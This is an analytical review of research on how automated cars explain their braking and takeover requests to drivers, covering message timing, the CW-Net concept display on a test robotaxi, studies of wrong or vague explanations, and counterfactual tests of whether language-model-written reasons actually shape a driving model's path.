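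A natural compromise is to give the what-message first and the reason only on request. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 people and a small talking robot in a simulated car. The robot sometimes gave the what and the why together, and sometimes gave only the what unless the driver said "more information" to hear the why.

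The two versions led to nearly the same takeover times. Drivers thought the short one responded faster and was clearer to use, but it required more effort because they had to work out the reason for themselves. Eighteen of the 30 preferred to hear everything at once. Nine never asked for more information, and some said asking would be dangerous with so little time. An explanation on request seems better suited to a parked car or a stationary forklift than to a takeover.

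For half of the participants, a third of the robot's information was wrong. These participants took longer to take over than the other half (2.45 seconds against 1.54). They also complied with fewer requests, but only when they had to ask for the reason. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the fuller message encouraged too much trust in an unreliable system. There were only nine refusals in about 240 requests, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

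A display avoids the delay of speech. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler et al., 2021) compared eight designs with a version that displayed no information, in an online study with 225 people. Participants felt better informed with the displays and preferred visual information without sound, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation. They were watching a monitor, so they could look at a display without risk. A driver who looks down at the dashboard during hard braking misses what is happening on the road, which is a good reason to use sound for the urgent part of a message even if people say they prefer visual information.

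### How far the car travels during a sentence

At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres a second, so it covers about 56 metres during a two-second sentence. That is farther than the roughly 48 metres it needs to stop when braking hard, at 8 m/s², on a dry road.

Suppose the sensors detect an obstacle 80 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once, it stops with about 32 metres to spare. If it finishes a two-second explanation before braking, only 24.4 metres are left, and it reaches the obstacle at a speed of

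$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)} = \sqrt{27.78^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24.4} \approx 19.5 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 70 km/h. Here $v$ is the initial speed in metres per second, $a$ the braking deceleration, $D$ the distance to the obstacle and $t$ the length of the message.

The car can brake and speak at once, so there is no good reason to delay braking for a message. But the whole stop takes only 3.5 seconds, and the driver needs some of that time to understand the words. The table shows roughly how long each message from the experiments takes to speak at 150 words a minute.

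| Message | Time to say it | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 0.8 s | 22 m |
| "Car is braking" | 1.2 s | 33 m |
| "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." | 2.4 s | 67 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 2.8 s | 78 m |
| The 35-word explanation in Wiehr's study | 14 s | 389 m |

Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for critical situations and the why-message alone for the rest, but critical situations leave the least time for the longer message. Before an emergency action there is time for only a tone or about two words, and those words should help the driver look in the right place. "Obstacle ahead" does this, whereas "Car is braking" only describes what the driver is about to feel. An explanation of why the car braked so hard, or why it didn't swerve instead, must wait until the car has stopped or the road is clear.

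A takeover request is more demanding, because the driver has to act as well as understand. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers travelling at 100 km/h had seven seconds, or 194 metres, before they would reach a collision ahead. The average takeover time across the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) is 2.72 seconds. If a driver listens to a seven-word sentence and then takes 2.72 seconds to respond, about 1.5 seconds and 41 metres remain, and the car can no longer stop in time. If the message is only "Obstacle ahead", 97 metres remain after the same response time.

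This calculation is pessimistic for the many drivers who will react before the sentence ends and optimistic for others, since the averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A quick takeover is also not necessarily a good one. Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had five seconds reacted faster than those who had seven, but drove worse. In another study they cite, drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control.

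The car has far more time to explain actions it can foresee. Before slowing for a bend or a lower speed limit, or changing route because of traffic, it can give a full sentence well in advance, as in Du's experiment. Thomas, who announced that study for the University of Michigan, reports co-author Lionel Robert's view that advance explanations will depend on better information about road and traffic conditions. Better information will help with roadworks and traffic jams, but Wiehr and colleagues say it is unrealistic to foresee 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light.

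An explanation may still be useful even if it has to be delayed. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride in virtual reality as passengers in a fully automated car. In one version, the car spoke at the start of every event. In the other, it delayed some messages by 20 seconds and left others out.

The delayed messages were about a blocked drop-off point and a later arrival time. Passengers rated them about as useful as the immediate ones and much less disruptive. Omitting a message lowered ratings more than delaying one. When the car stopped for a pedestrian without a message, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39 on a seven-point scale, although the passengers were watching the road. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust was almost the same in the two versions (4.95 and 4.96).

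None of the delayed messages explained an emergency, and the participants were passengers without pedals. Still, the study and the results from Körber and Dixon are a reasonable basis for a two-part message in a car that brakes by itself, although none of these experiments tested that combination. The car would give the message "Obstacle ahead" immediately, then add something like "Braked for a cyclist from the right" when the driver has attention to spare.

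### Drivers who know that nothing can happen to them

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt, a limitation that Koo and Du both acknowledge. Taylor's simulator steered round the obstacle if a driver ignored the request, to spare participants the distress of a crash, so refusing had no consequences. The lack of danger may also be why explanations did not reduce anxiety in Du's experiment. Average anxiety was only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, so it had little room to fall. Du and colleagues prefer the explanation that their participants had no driving to do. They cite a contrasting 2016 experiment by Koo's group, in which people were driving and advance alerts did lower anxiety.

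Telling participants that the car is dangerous seems to be a poor substitute for actual danger. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people real recordings of automated cars after an introduction that stressed the risks, stressed the safety benefits or mentioned neither. The introduction did not significantly affect trust, but the car's errors did.

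Participants also learn to expect surprises. Du's car did something unexpected every minute or two, and Taylor's drivers faced several takeover requests in about seven minutes. One of Wiehr's participants reported paying more attention to the road, and less to the game, with each new scenario. *Adaptive Time Budgets* tried to prevent this by issuing the request at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took over. Participants can't predict the exact second, but after the first time they know that another request will come within a minute. Taylor's drivers always heard the full explanations on their first drive and the short version on their second, so the effect of the message can't be separated from any effect of practice.

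A real driver may go months between automatic emergency stops, so simulator drivers are probably better prepared, and their times probably underestimate how many seconds real drivers need. Comparisons between messages should be more reliable, because every group in a study is equally prepared. Even so, a simulator could understate both the benefit of an explanation and the harm of a long one, because drivers who expect a staged hazard have less need of a reason and more attention to spare.

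The 2025 review of takeover times cites 1,143 takeovers on real roads in cars from four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. This range includes the 2.72-second average across studies, which is some reassurance that the average is about the right size. However, the real-road data date from 2019 or earlier, when the people driving such cars were mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

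*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that much takeover research relies on simulators because they let experimenters control timing, traffic and urgency. It adds that takeover time alone is not a measure of safety, because mental load and understanding of the situation affect how well the driver performs after taking over. A carmaker that uses the seven seconds from simulator experiments should treat them as a minimum for a driver who was half expecting the request.

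## A test robotaxi that stopped for reasons its driver misread

In the simulator experiments, the researchers had placed the obstacle that made the car brake, so they could record "Obstacle ahead" beforehand and be sure it was true. A real car's explanation has to come from its own software, and if a neural network chooses the path, even the engineers who trained it may not know why the car braked.

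Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a method for extracting the reason for a decision, and tried it on a real robotaxi. The car belonged to Motional, a self-driving vehicle company that worked on the method with MIT. As in most tests of such cars, a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if something went wrong. Safety drivers are professionals and, unlike the passengers in many of the earlier studies, are responsible for the car. *Nature* published the final version of the work on 2 September 2026, with different user studies from those in the 2024 preprint.

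### Scoring paths by named concepts

Motional's planner considers a set of candidate paths, each a possible course and speed for the next few seconds. For each path, one part of the network (the encoder) condenses the scene and the path into a long list of numbers. A scoring layer then turns the list into a single score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. In simplified notation, with $x$ for the scene and $\tau_i$ for the $i$-th path:

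$$z_i = f(x, \tau_i), \qquad s_i = g(z_i)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $z_i$ the list of numbers, $g$ the scoring layer and $s_i$ the score. The difficulty is that the numbers in $z_i$ mean nothing to a person. CW-Net removes $g$ and puts two new parts in its place:

$$\hat{c}_i = c(z_i), \qquad s_i = h(\hat{c}_i)$$

The first part, $c$, is a classifier that converts the list of numbers into a value between 0 and 1 for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second part, $h$, scores the path using only those values.

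The encoder stays frozen, so the wrapped planner condenses the scene exactly as the original did. Only the two new parts are trained. The classifier learned its concepts from 130 million labeled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), and the final layer learned to imitate the original planner's choices. The design is a concept bottleneck model, which *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model that routes its predictions through intermediate concepts that people can ideally understand. CW-Net's particular advantage is that it can be fitted to an existing planner.

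To illustrate the scoring, suppose there are only three concepts and two paths, and $h$ is a weighted sum, with the weights in brackets.

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle (−5) | Close to cyclist (−8) | Keeping up speed (+3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | −1.9 |
| Stop | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.4 |

The car stops because −1.4 is the higher score. If the value for the stopped vehicle had been 0.20 on both paths, carrying on would have scored 1.6 and the car would have kept going. The cyclist concept has the largest weight but the same value on both paths, so it does not affect the choice.

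The table amounts to a contrastive explanation for a driver who expected the car to carry on. The test car's simpler dashboard only listed the concepts active at that moment, and the driver had to work out which of them mattered.

### What faithfulness by construction guarantees

CW-Net's display shows the same concept values that the planner's final layer uses to score the paths. If something on the road leaves every concept value unchanged, it cannot change the scores, so it cannot affect the planner's choice. This design makes the explanation faithful, and nobody has to check afterwards whether the stated reason matches the real one. A language model could describe the scene and suggest a reason for braking much more fluently, but that reason could be excellent and still have nothing to do with why the car braked.

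The guarantee applies to the wrapped planner, which is the one driving the car. The original planner may have had different reasons, since CW-Net learned to copy its choices in a new way. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the project, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1% when the team compared CW-Net with leading planners. This is good evidence that the wrapper does little harm to the driving, but weaker evidence that it preserves the original planner's reasons, because two planners can drive equally well and brake for different things.

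A concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. The final layer receives a number, say 0.31 for "close to cyclist", and learns to use it in whatever way best reproduces the original planner's choices. If the values for cyclists happen to be slightly higher on wet roads, the layer can use them to detect rain. Researchers call this leakage, and it affects concept bottleneck models generally. The number on the display would still be a true cause of the decision, but its label would be misleading.

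Kenny and colleagues also used a second version, in which the classifier $c$ runs alongside the original scoring layer $g$. In this version, $g$ still chooses the path, while $c$ identifies concepts in the same list of numbers. The planner may well have relied on those concepts, but the output of $c$ has no effect on the choice, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful. This version supplied the explanation for one of the three incidents in the preprint.

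### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

In that incident, the robotaxi stopped near a pick-up zone, and the concepts pointed to the parked cars nearby as the reason. The zone is easy to blame because a robotaxi has an obvious reason to stop there. A driver who has the right explanation knows where to expect the next stop. If the parked cars are responsible, the car may stop beside a row of them anywhere, whereas if the zone is responsible, it should stop there even when the kerb is empty. But because the concepts came from the parallel version, the explanation is closer to a well-informed diagnosis than to a readout of the decision.

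In the second incident, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped.

Removing the cone was a good test because the two explanations predicted different results. It showed that the car would stop without the cone. It did not prove that the stopped-vehicle concept was responsible, since the other features of that stretch of track were still there too. A more direct check, based on the formula, would be to set the stopped-vehicle value to zero in a recording, recalculate the scores and see whether the planner now chooses to continue.

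Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle on the basis of its training data. The display showed the concept that made the planner stop, but could not show what in the scene had activated it. Knowing the concept was enough for the driver to predict that the car would stop at the same place with or without a cone. The engineers, who eventually fixed the fault, also needed to know what had activated the concept.

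In the third incident, the car appeared to drive well, consistently stopping as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver thought it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" was low. The driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) explains that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner kept choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system braked each time the car got too close.

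CW-Net's display contributed one clue, the low value, and the investigators worked out the rest, although MIT News tells the story as if CW-Net had revealed the whole sequence. The clue was useful because the classifier has no access to the camera images and works only from the planner's list of numbers. If a cyclist is in plain view and the classifier can't find one, the planner may not have the information either.

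In each case the driver learned something by comparing the display with the road. In the cone case, the display showed a vehicle when the road was empty, and in the cyclist case it failed to show the cyclist. At the pick-up zone, the display correctly showed parked cars, but they were no reason to stop. Drivers can make this comparison with a quick glance out of the windscreen, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

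### A right action for a wrong reason

Unlike the usual counter-intuitive decision, the car's decision in the cyclist incident surprised nobody, because the driver would have done the same. If the car had given explanations only on request, or only after sharp or unusual manoeuvres, the fault might never have been found.

The reason a car stops matters partly because it affects the safety margin. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a car approaches a cyclist at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second. A planner that takes the cyclist into account can brake gently, at 2 m/s², starting 31 metres away. An emergency system that brakes at 8 m/s² can wait until the gap is 7.7 metres. On a dry road, both cars stop in time. If the road is slippery and the tyres can manage only 4 m/s², the first car still has plenty of room, but the second reaches the cyclist at 28 km/h if it has not allowed for the surface.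 A well-designed emergency system would leave some reserve, but it would still brake late, because it is meant to act only in an emergency.

The other reason is redundancy. If the planner and the emergency system each miss one cyclist in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both miss the same cyclist once in 10,000 encounters. If the planner ignores cyclists altogether, the car fails to respond to one in a hundred. The driver can't see the difference, because in 99 of every 100 encounters the car stops either way. Each successful stop even strengthens the driver's trust in the planner, although only the emergency system responded to the cyclist.

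The driver had some reason to rely on the car, which as a whole stopped for the cyclist every time on the track. But the driver's mental model was wrong, and that would have mattered as soon as conditions changed, for instance if a cyclist appeared late from the side or an engineer had switched off the emergency system for a test. A supervising driver can learn of the fault from one low number on a screen. According to MIT News, a driver who knows about the fault can slow down or switch to manual driving earlier in similar situations.

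### Asking other people what the car was doing

The track incidents involved very few safety drivers, so the team also ran studies online. In the 2024 preprint's study, 120 people judged the incidents and rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who were given CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who were not.

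The difference is large but not very surprising, because people who have just read "approaching stopped vehicle" will naturally be less inclined to blame a cone. The same would probably be true if the display were wrong. In all three incidents the driver was mistaken and the explanation was better than the driver's, so a participant who believed every explanation would have done very well. To find out whether explanations help people tell good reasons from bad ones, the study would have needed incidents in which the driver was right and the display misleading. Kenny and colleagues also dropped a fourth situation from the study afterwards, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact averages.

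The studies in the *Nature* version address part of this problem by asking people to predict what the car will do. Researchers can check predictions against events, whereas agreement with a belief shows only that someone has changed their mind. The Rundown reports that one study involved 9 experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another, on situational awareness, analysed 99 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks. Some received concept explanations and others received information about speed and steering. This comparison is sensible because any extra information might make people watch more closely. The concept explanations improved predictions, including those about surprising events.

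| Study | Participants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 120 | Agreement with the driver's mistaken belief | 3.37 with explanations, 5.46 without |
| *Nature*, first study | 9 experts and 30 non-experts | Prediction of the car's behaviour | Better with explanations |
| *Nature*, situational awareness | 99 | Prediction, compared with speed and steering information | Better with concepts, also for surprising events |

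The 99-person study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, which makes its scenes more varied than those on a test track. But a person was driving the car during the recordings, so the planner's mistakes could not affect the car's movement. The recordings therefore cannot show whether viewers would have recognised such a mistake in time to prevent an accident.

The online participants could not brake the car, so the only evidence that an explanation changed how someone supervised it is the safety driver's extra caution around the cyclist. That caution turned out to be appropriate, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one situation on a private track, with a trained professional who was there to look for faults. The Rundown notes that nobody has yet established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

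### Most of the alarms were false

According to the preprint, the concept classifier detects 77% of real occurrences (its recall), and 23% of its detections are real (its precision). If a stopped vehicle was ahead on 100 occasions, the classifier would report it on 77 of them, and would also report about 258 stopped vehicles that weren't there. MIT News states that the size of the training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the low precision in the preprint. The classifier may have improved since 2024, but The Rundown reports that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still show errors.

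Low precision is less damaging when the concept is rare. Suppose a cyclist is nearby in 200 of 10,000 moments. The classifier would detect 154 of them and raise 516 false alarms. When the display shows a cyclist, the chance that one is there rises from 2% to 23%, and when it shows none, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The display is therefore informative, but a driver who believed every alarm would be wrong three times out of four.

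Precision measures how well the concepts match the road, so some information the driver needs counts as error. When the display showed a stopped vehicle beside the cone, that would have counted as a false alarm, but it correctly explained the stop. A faithful explanation of a planner that makes mistakes must sometimes describe things that don't exist. However, a driver can't tell such a case from a classifier error that had almost no influence on the chosen path, because both show a stopped vehicle on an empty road. If the car brakes at that moment, the concept probably matters. If it drives on normally, as it would during most false alarms, the driver gradually learns to ignore the display.

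The cyclist incident depends on the opposite error, a miss. With a recall of 77%, the classifier misses about a quarter of the things that are there, so a single low value beside a real cyclist is weak evidence of a fault in the planner. Several low values in a row are stronger evidence, but less so than if the errors were independent, because the same track, cyclist and angle of approach may cause the same error each time. The driver was right to be careful, and the engineers were right to investigate before drawing a conclusion. An ordinary driver has no engineers to ask and, after a few unnecessary scares, might start to ignore low values too.

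The list of concepts also limits what the display can explain. A planner can brake only for reasons that pass through the named concepts, so if the real trigger is not on the list, the display will show whichever listed concepts it activates. For example, a shadow might appear as a stopped vehicle. This may still help the driver predict the next stop, but it would lead an engineer to look for the cause in the wrong place.

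### From the test track to an ordinary car

Motional deliberately used an earlier, experimental planner. Tomov describes it as competitive but with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help to explain. This was a reasonable way to find interesting failures, but the three incidents don't show how often a finished product would stop for a wrong reason. According to The Rundown's summary, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner.

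According to the page, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display in a production car must not distract them. A safety driver on a track can approach the same cyclist several times and study the numbers, but a driver whose car brakes unexpectedly on the road has no time for that. The changing probabilities are much more useful afterwards, to a driver who wants to know whether the car will do it again or to an engineer with a recording. Lead author Eoin Kenny suggests passing the data on to engineers, which is probably the most convincing use of the method for now.

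For the driver, the most important omission is the emergency system. CW-Net explains how the planner scored its paths, but on the track with the cyclist, the car did not follow the planner's preferred path. When the car braked, even a perfectly faithful display would have given the planner's reasons for driving on. Many cars with driver assistance similarly use one function to hold the speed or the lane and another to brake in an emergency, so the driver first needs to know which one acted.

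This doesn't require a neural network. The car's software can register when the emergency system overrides the planner, and it could give a message such as "Emergency braking: cyclist not in planned path" once the car has stopped. The driver would learn about the fault after the first stop, without having to notice that a number was too low.

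## Cars that give a wrong or unfaithful reason

The reason a car gives for braking can be false about the road, as when the car brakes for a pedestrian and the display reads "cyclist crossing". It can also be true about the road but unfaithful, meaning it isn't why the car braked, as when the car brakes for a pedestrian and the display names a nearby school. A message can have either fault without the other, as the table shows for a car that brakes near a school.

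| What made the car brake | Message | True about the road | Names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | "Pedestrian crossing" | Yes | Yes |
| A pedestrian | "School ahead" | Yes | No |
| A shadow that the software took for a cyclist | "Cyclist crossing" | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian | "Roadworks ahead", when there are none | No | No |

A driver who looks at the road can spot the error in the last two messages, but not in "School ahead". Researchers have therefore studied false reasons by showing them to people, and unfaithful reasons by experimenting on the software.

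### A pedestrian announced as a cyclist

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. The scenes ranged from parallel parking to a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each participant watched three versions of nine scenes. The car drove identically in each version of a scene, but its explanation, spoken and shown on the dashboard, differed.

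One version was accurate, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another stated the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." In the third, both the action and the reason were wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control.

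| | Accurate | Wrong why | Wrong what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant. People disliked the wrong explanations, and they also rated the driving as worse even though only the words had changed. Kaufman and colleagues found the lower driving ratings surprising.

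The lower rating is less surprising if viewers assume that the same software recognises the pedestrian, chooses the action and writes the message. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also misjudge how fast the pedestrian will move, so a lower rating is sensible. If a separate program writes the messages, the mistake is not evidence about the driving, and a person who takes over because of it shows underreliance. The participants couldn't tell which kind of car they were watching, and most drivers can't tell either. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, but recognise that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

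The study's design probably contributed to the size of the effect. Participants saw the same scene three times with different messages, which made the errors very easy to notice. They said afterwards that accurate explanations mattered more to them than the car's driving ability, but the driving had never varied. Because every version included a message, the study doesn't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was no lower at the end than at the start, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

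When a wrong what-message announced an action that would have caused a crash, satisfaction and confidence in the driving fell by almost another half point. Comfort appeared to fall by a similar amount, but this result was uncertain. Willingness to rely on the car did not change significantly, perhaps because it was already so low.

People were less comfortable, less confident and less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered more harmful. They were more willing to rely on it in more difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could do better. A wrong why-message reduced comfort more when the scene was more difficult and less when it was more harmful. When the what-message was wrong as well, neither difficulty nor harmfulness made a significant difference to comfort.

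This pattern is odd, and designers shouldn't rely much on it. Harm and difficulty were strongly correlated (0.69) across only 24 scenes, and a statistical model that includes two such similar measures can give them opposite signs by chance.

The main worry with driver assistance is that a driver who loses confidence in the system might take over at a bad moment. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation could lead to this, but they didn't test it, because their participants only watched.

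### Vague explanations that can't be wrong

If a car's software often confuses cyclists with pedestrians, the car can avoid naming the wrong one by announcing a "road user". Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this at Oxford with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator (*A Transparency Paradox?*, 2024). Each person took three rides of about four minutes as a passenger and pressed a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

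On one ride, the explanations were vague. They described traffic lights as "traffic signs" without giving the colour, and cars, bicycles and motorbikes all as "vehicles". The explanations on the other two rides were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. Typical errors were calling a pedestrian a cyclist or reporting that a green light was switched off. The errors did not affect the driving.

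| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The data don't support the claim in the paper's summary that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety. The average safety score for the vague ride was only 0.04 points below that of the ride with specific, mostly accurate explanations, and the difference was not significant. The vague ride didn't differ significantly from the ride with many errors either, although that gap was a full point.

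Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. Omeiza and colleagues call this a transparency paradox, because more openness made passengers more anxious. But when nearly all the specific explanations were right, passengers were no more anxious than with vague ones. Learning how often the car misread the road upset them. Passengers also wanted to take over more on the ride with many errors than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the other ride with specific explanations.

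One passenger liked the vague wording because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding", but vague wording can give this impression however often the car is wrong. A car that misreads half of what it encounters would announce the same "vehicle ahead" as one that misreads a twentieth, and the passenger would feel equally safe in both. With specific messages, a passenger would probably notice the worse car's mistakes within a minute.

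Whether a car should tell its occupants about a recognition error depends on what they can do about it. A robotaxi passenger gains little from hearing that the car has mistaken a van for a bus, and the operating company can record such errors without announcing them. A driver who supervises the car needs to know if it can't recognise a green light, because the same fault might later make it stop at one. Vague messages are also harder to check against what is visible on the road.

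Vagueness is more defensible when it reflects uncertainty. If the software detects somebody crossing with high confidence but can't classify them as walking or cycling, "someone crossing" is the accurate message. The Oxford study applied vague wording to everything, including lights whose colour the car had recognised correctly. A better rule would be to name the object when the software's confidence is high and otherwise use the broader word, while recording the uncertainty for the engineers.

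### Writing a reason and choosing a path

So far the researchers had written the errors themselves. In newer driving software, a language model writes the reasons.

The British company Wayve was an early developer of such software. Its LINGO-1 model (2023) commented on driving scenes and answered questions about them but didn't control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) produced both a commentary and a path for the car to follow. Engineers call this type of system a vision-language-action model because it takes in camera images and generates words and movements.

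NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a current example. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model with written reasons, the software works in two steps. A vision-language model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, such as that the car should slow for a stopped vehicle. A second network, the action expert, then generates a path for the next six seconds. With $x$ for the images and motion, $r$ for the reason and $\tau$ for the path:

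$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \tau \sim p(\tau \mid x, r)$$

The path can therefore depend on the reason, but it doesn't have to. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to the written text and to everything the first network computed from the images and the car's motion. The action expert could learn to choose the path from the images alone, in which case $p(\tau \mid x, r) = p(\tau \mid x)$ and the reason would have no influence. In CW-Net, by contrast, the final layer receives only the concepts on the display.

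The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other designs that don't try to connect the text to the path. These models derive each separately from the same visual features, partly because writing out a long argument is too slow for driving.

The training data are another reason for caution. NVIDIA's annotators watched two seconds of a recorded drive and marked what might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking the two. Strict rules required them to prefer the immediate cause, so they would write that a car waiting third in a queue stopped for the car in front, not for the red light. Annotators produced or checked about a tenth of the data, and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way.

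This should produce much better explanations than "be cautious", which according to the paper appears too often in earlier datasets. But the procedure doesn't include asking the driver, so the training sentences are an observer's best guesses at the driver's reasons, and a model trained to imitate them learns to write good guesses.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reason and the path, which improved agreement by 37%. Agreement doesn't prove that the reason is faithful, since a passenger who says "we're slowing for that lorry" also agrees with the driving without influencing it. The reasons did seem to help the model learn, as it planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult scenes than a version trained only on paths. NVIDIA has also driven the model on city streets. Its *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November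 2026) deals with fitting such models into a car's own computer.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

A direct test of faithfulness is to change the written reason, keep the images the same and see whether the car takes a different path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed the stated decision, inserted a decision from another scene or deleted the text. Because any rewording might affect a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the camera images.

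In Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to the first model, reversing the decision in the stated reason moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the reason did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. That conclusion depends on the comparison, because blanking the cameras removes nearly everything the car needs to drive. By the end of the path, the reversed reason had moved the car by 2.09 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

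Deleting the reason had practically no more effect than rewording it. A wrong reason can push Alpamayo-1.5 off its path, but without any reason the model plans much the same path from the images and the car's own motion. In normal driving, the reason shown on the screen may therefore add little to the model's decision.

When the reason given by AutoVLA, another of the four models, mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the meaning of the reason affected the path less than deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler. A driver would find the explanations very convincing, and they would usually describe the manoeuvre correctly, but their content had little effect on where the car went.

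Alpamayo-1.5 did much worse on this comparison. Its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is about chance level. The measure may understate how often its path matched the stated manoeuvre, because many of these manoeuvres are small nudges within the lane to pass an obstacle. Six seconds later, the car may be back in the middle of the lane or following a bend the other way.

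Other tests of the same model gave conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that the model's reasoning affects its actions. The methods and scenes differ, so both results may be right, but they are a poor basis for promising a driver that the displayed reason is why the car braked.

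### From a stated fact to a different path

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) kept the language model outside the planner, which makes its influence easier to trace. They froze an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, and had the language model fill in a fact sheet from the camera images, including the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the length of free road. They then examined whether the facts were right, whether they changed the path and whether the change improved the driving.

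They tried two ways of using the facts. In one, a trained network received the facts as extra input, either to re-rank the planner's 32 candidate paths or as part of a retrained final stage. In the other, fixed rules removed any path that contradicted a fact, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light, and the planner chose from the rest. The table gives the results on difficult simulated scenes. A higher score means better driving.

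| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Network that re-ranks the paths | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Retrained final stage | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Fixed rules | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed rules, with exact facts from maps and annotations | 41.2 | 45.6 |

When the researchers removed the facts, the re-ranking network chose a different path in more than a third of cases, so it was clearly using them. But it didn't drive any better with them, and only about half of its chosen paths were consistent with the fact sheet. Nobody could tell which fact had influenced the choice of path, so a message based on the sheet would have been a guess.

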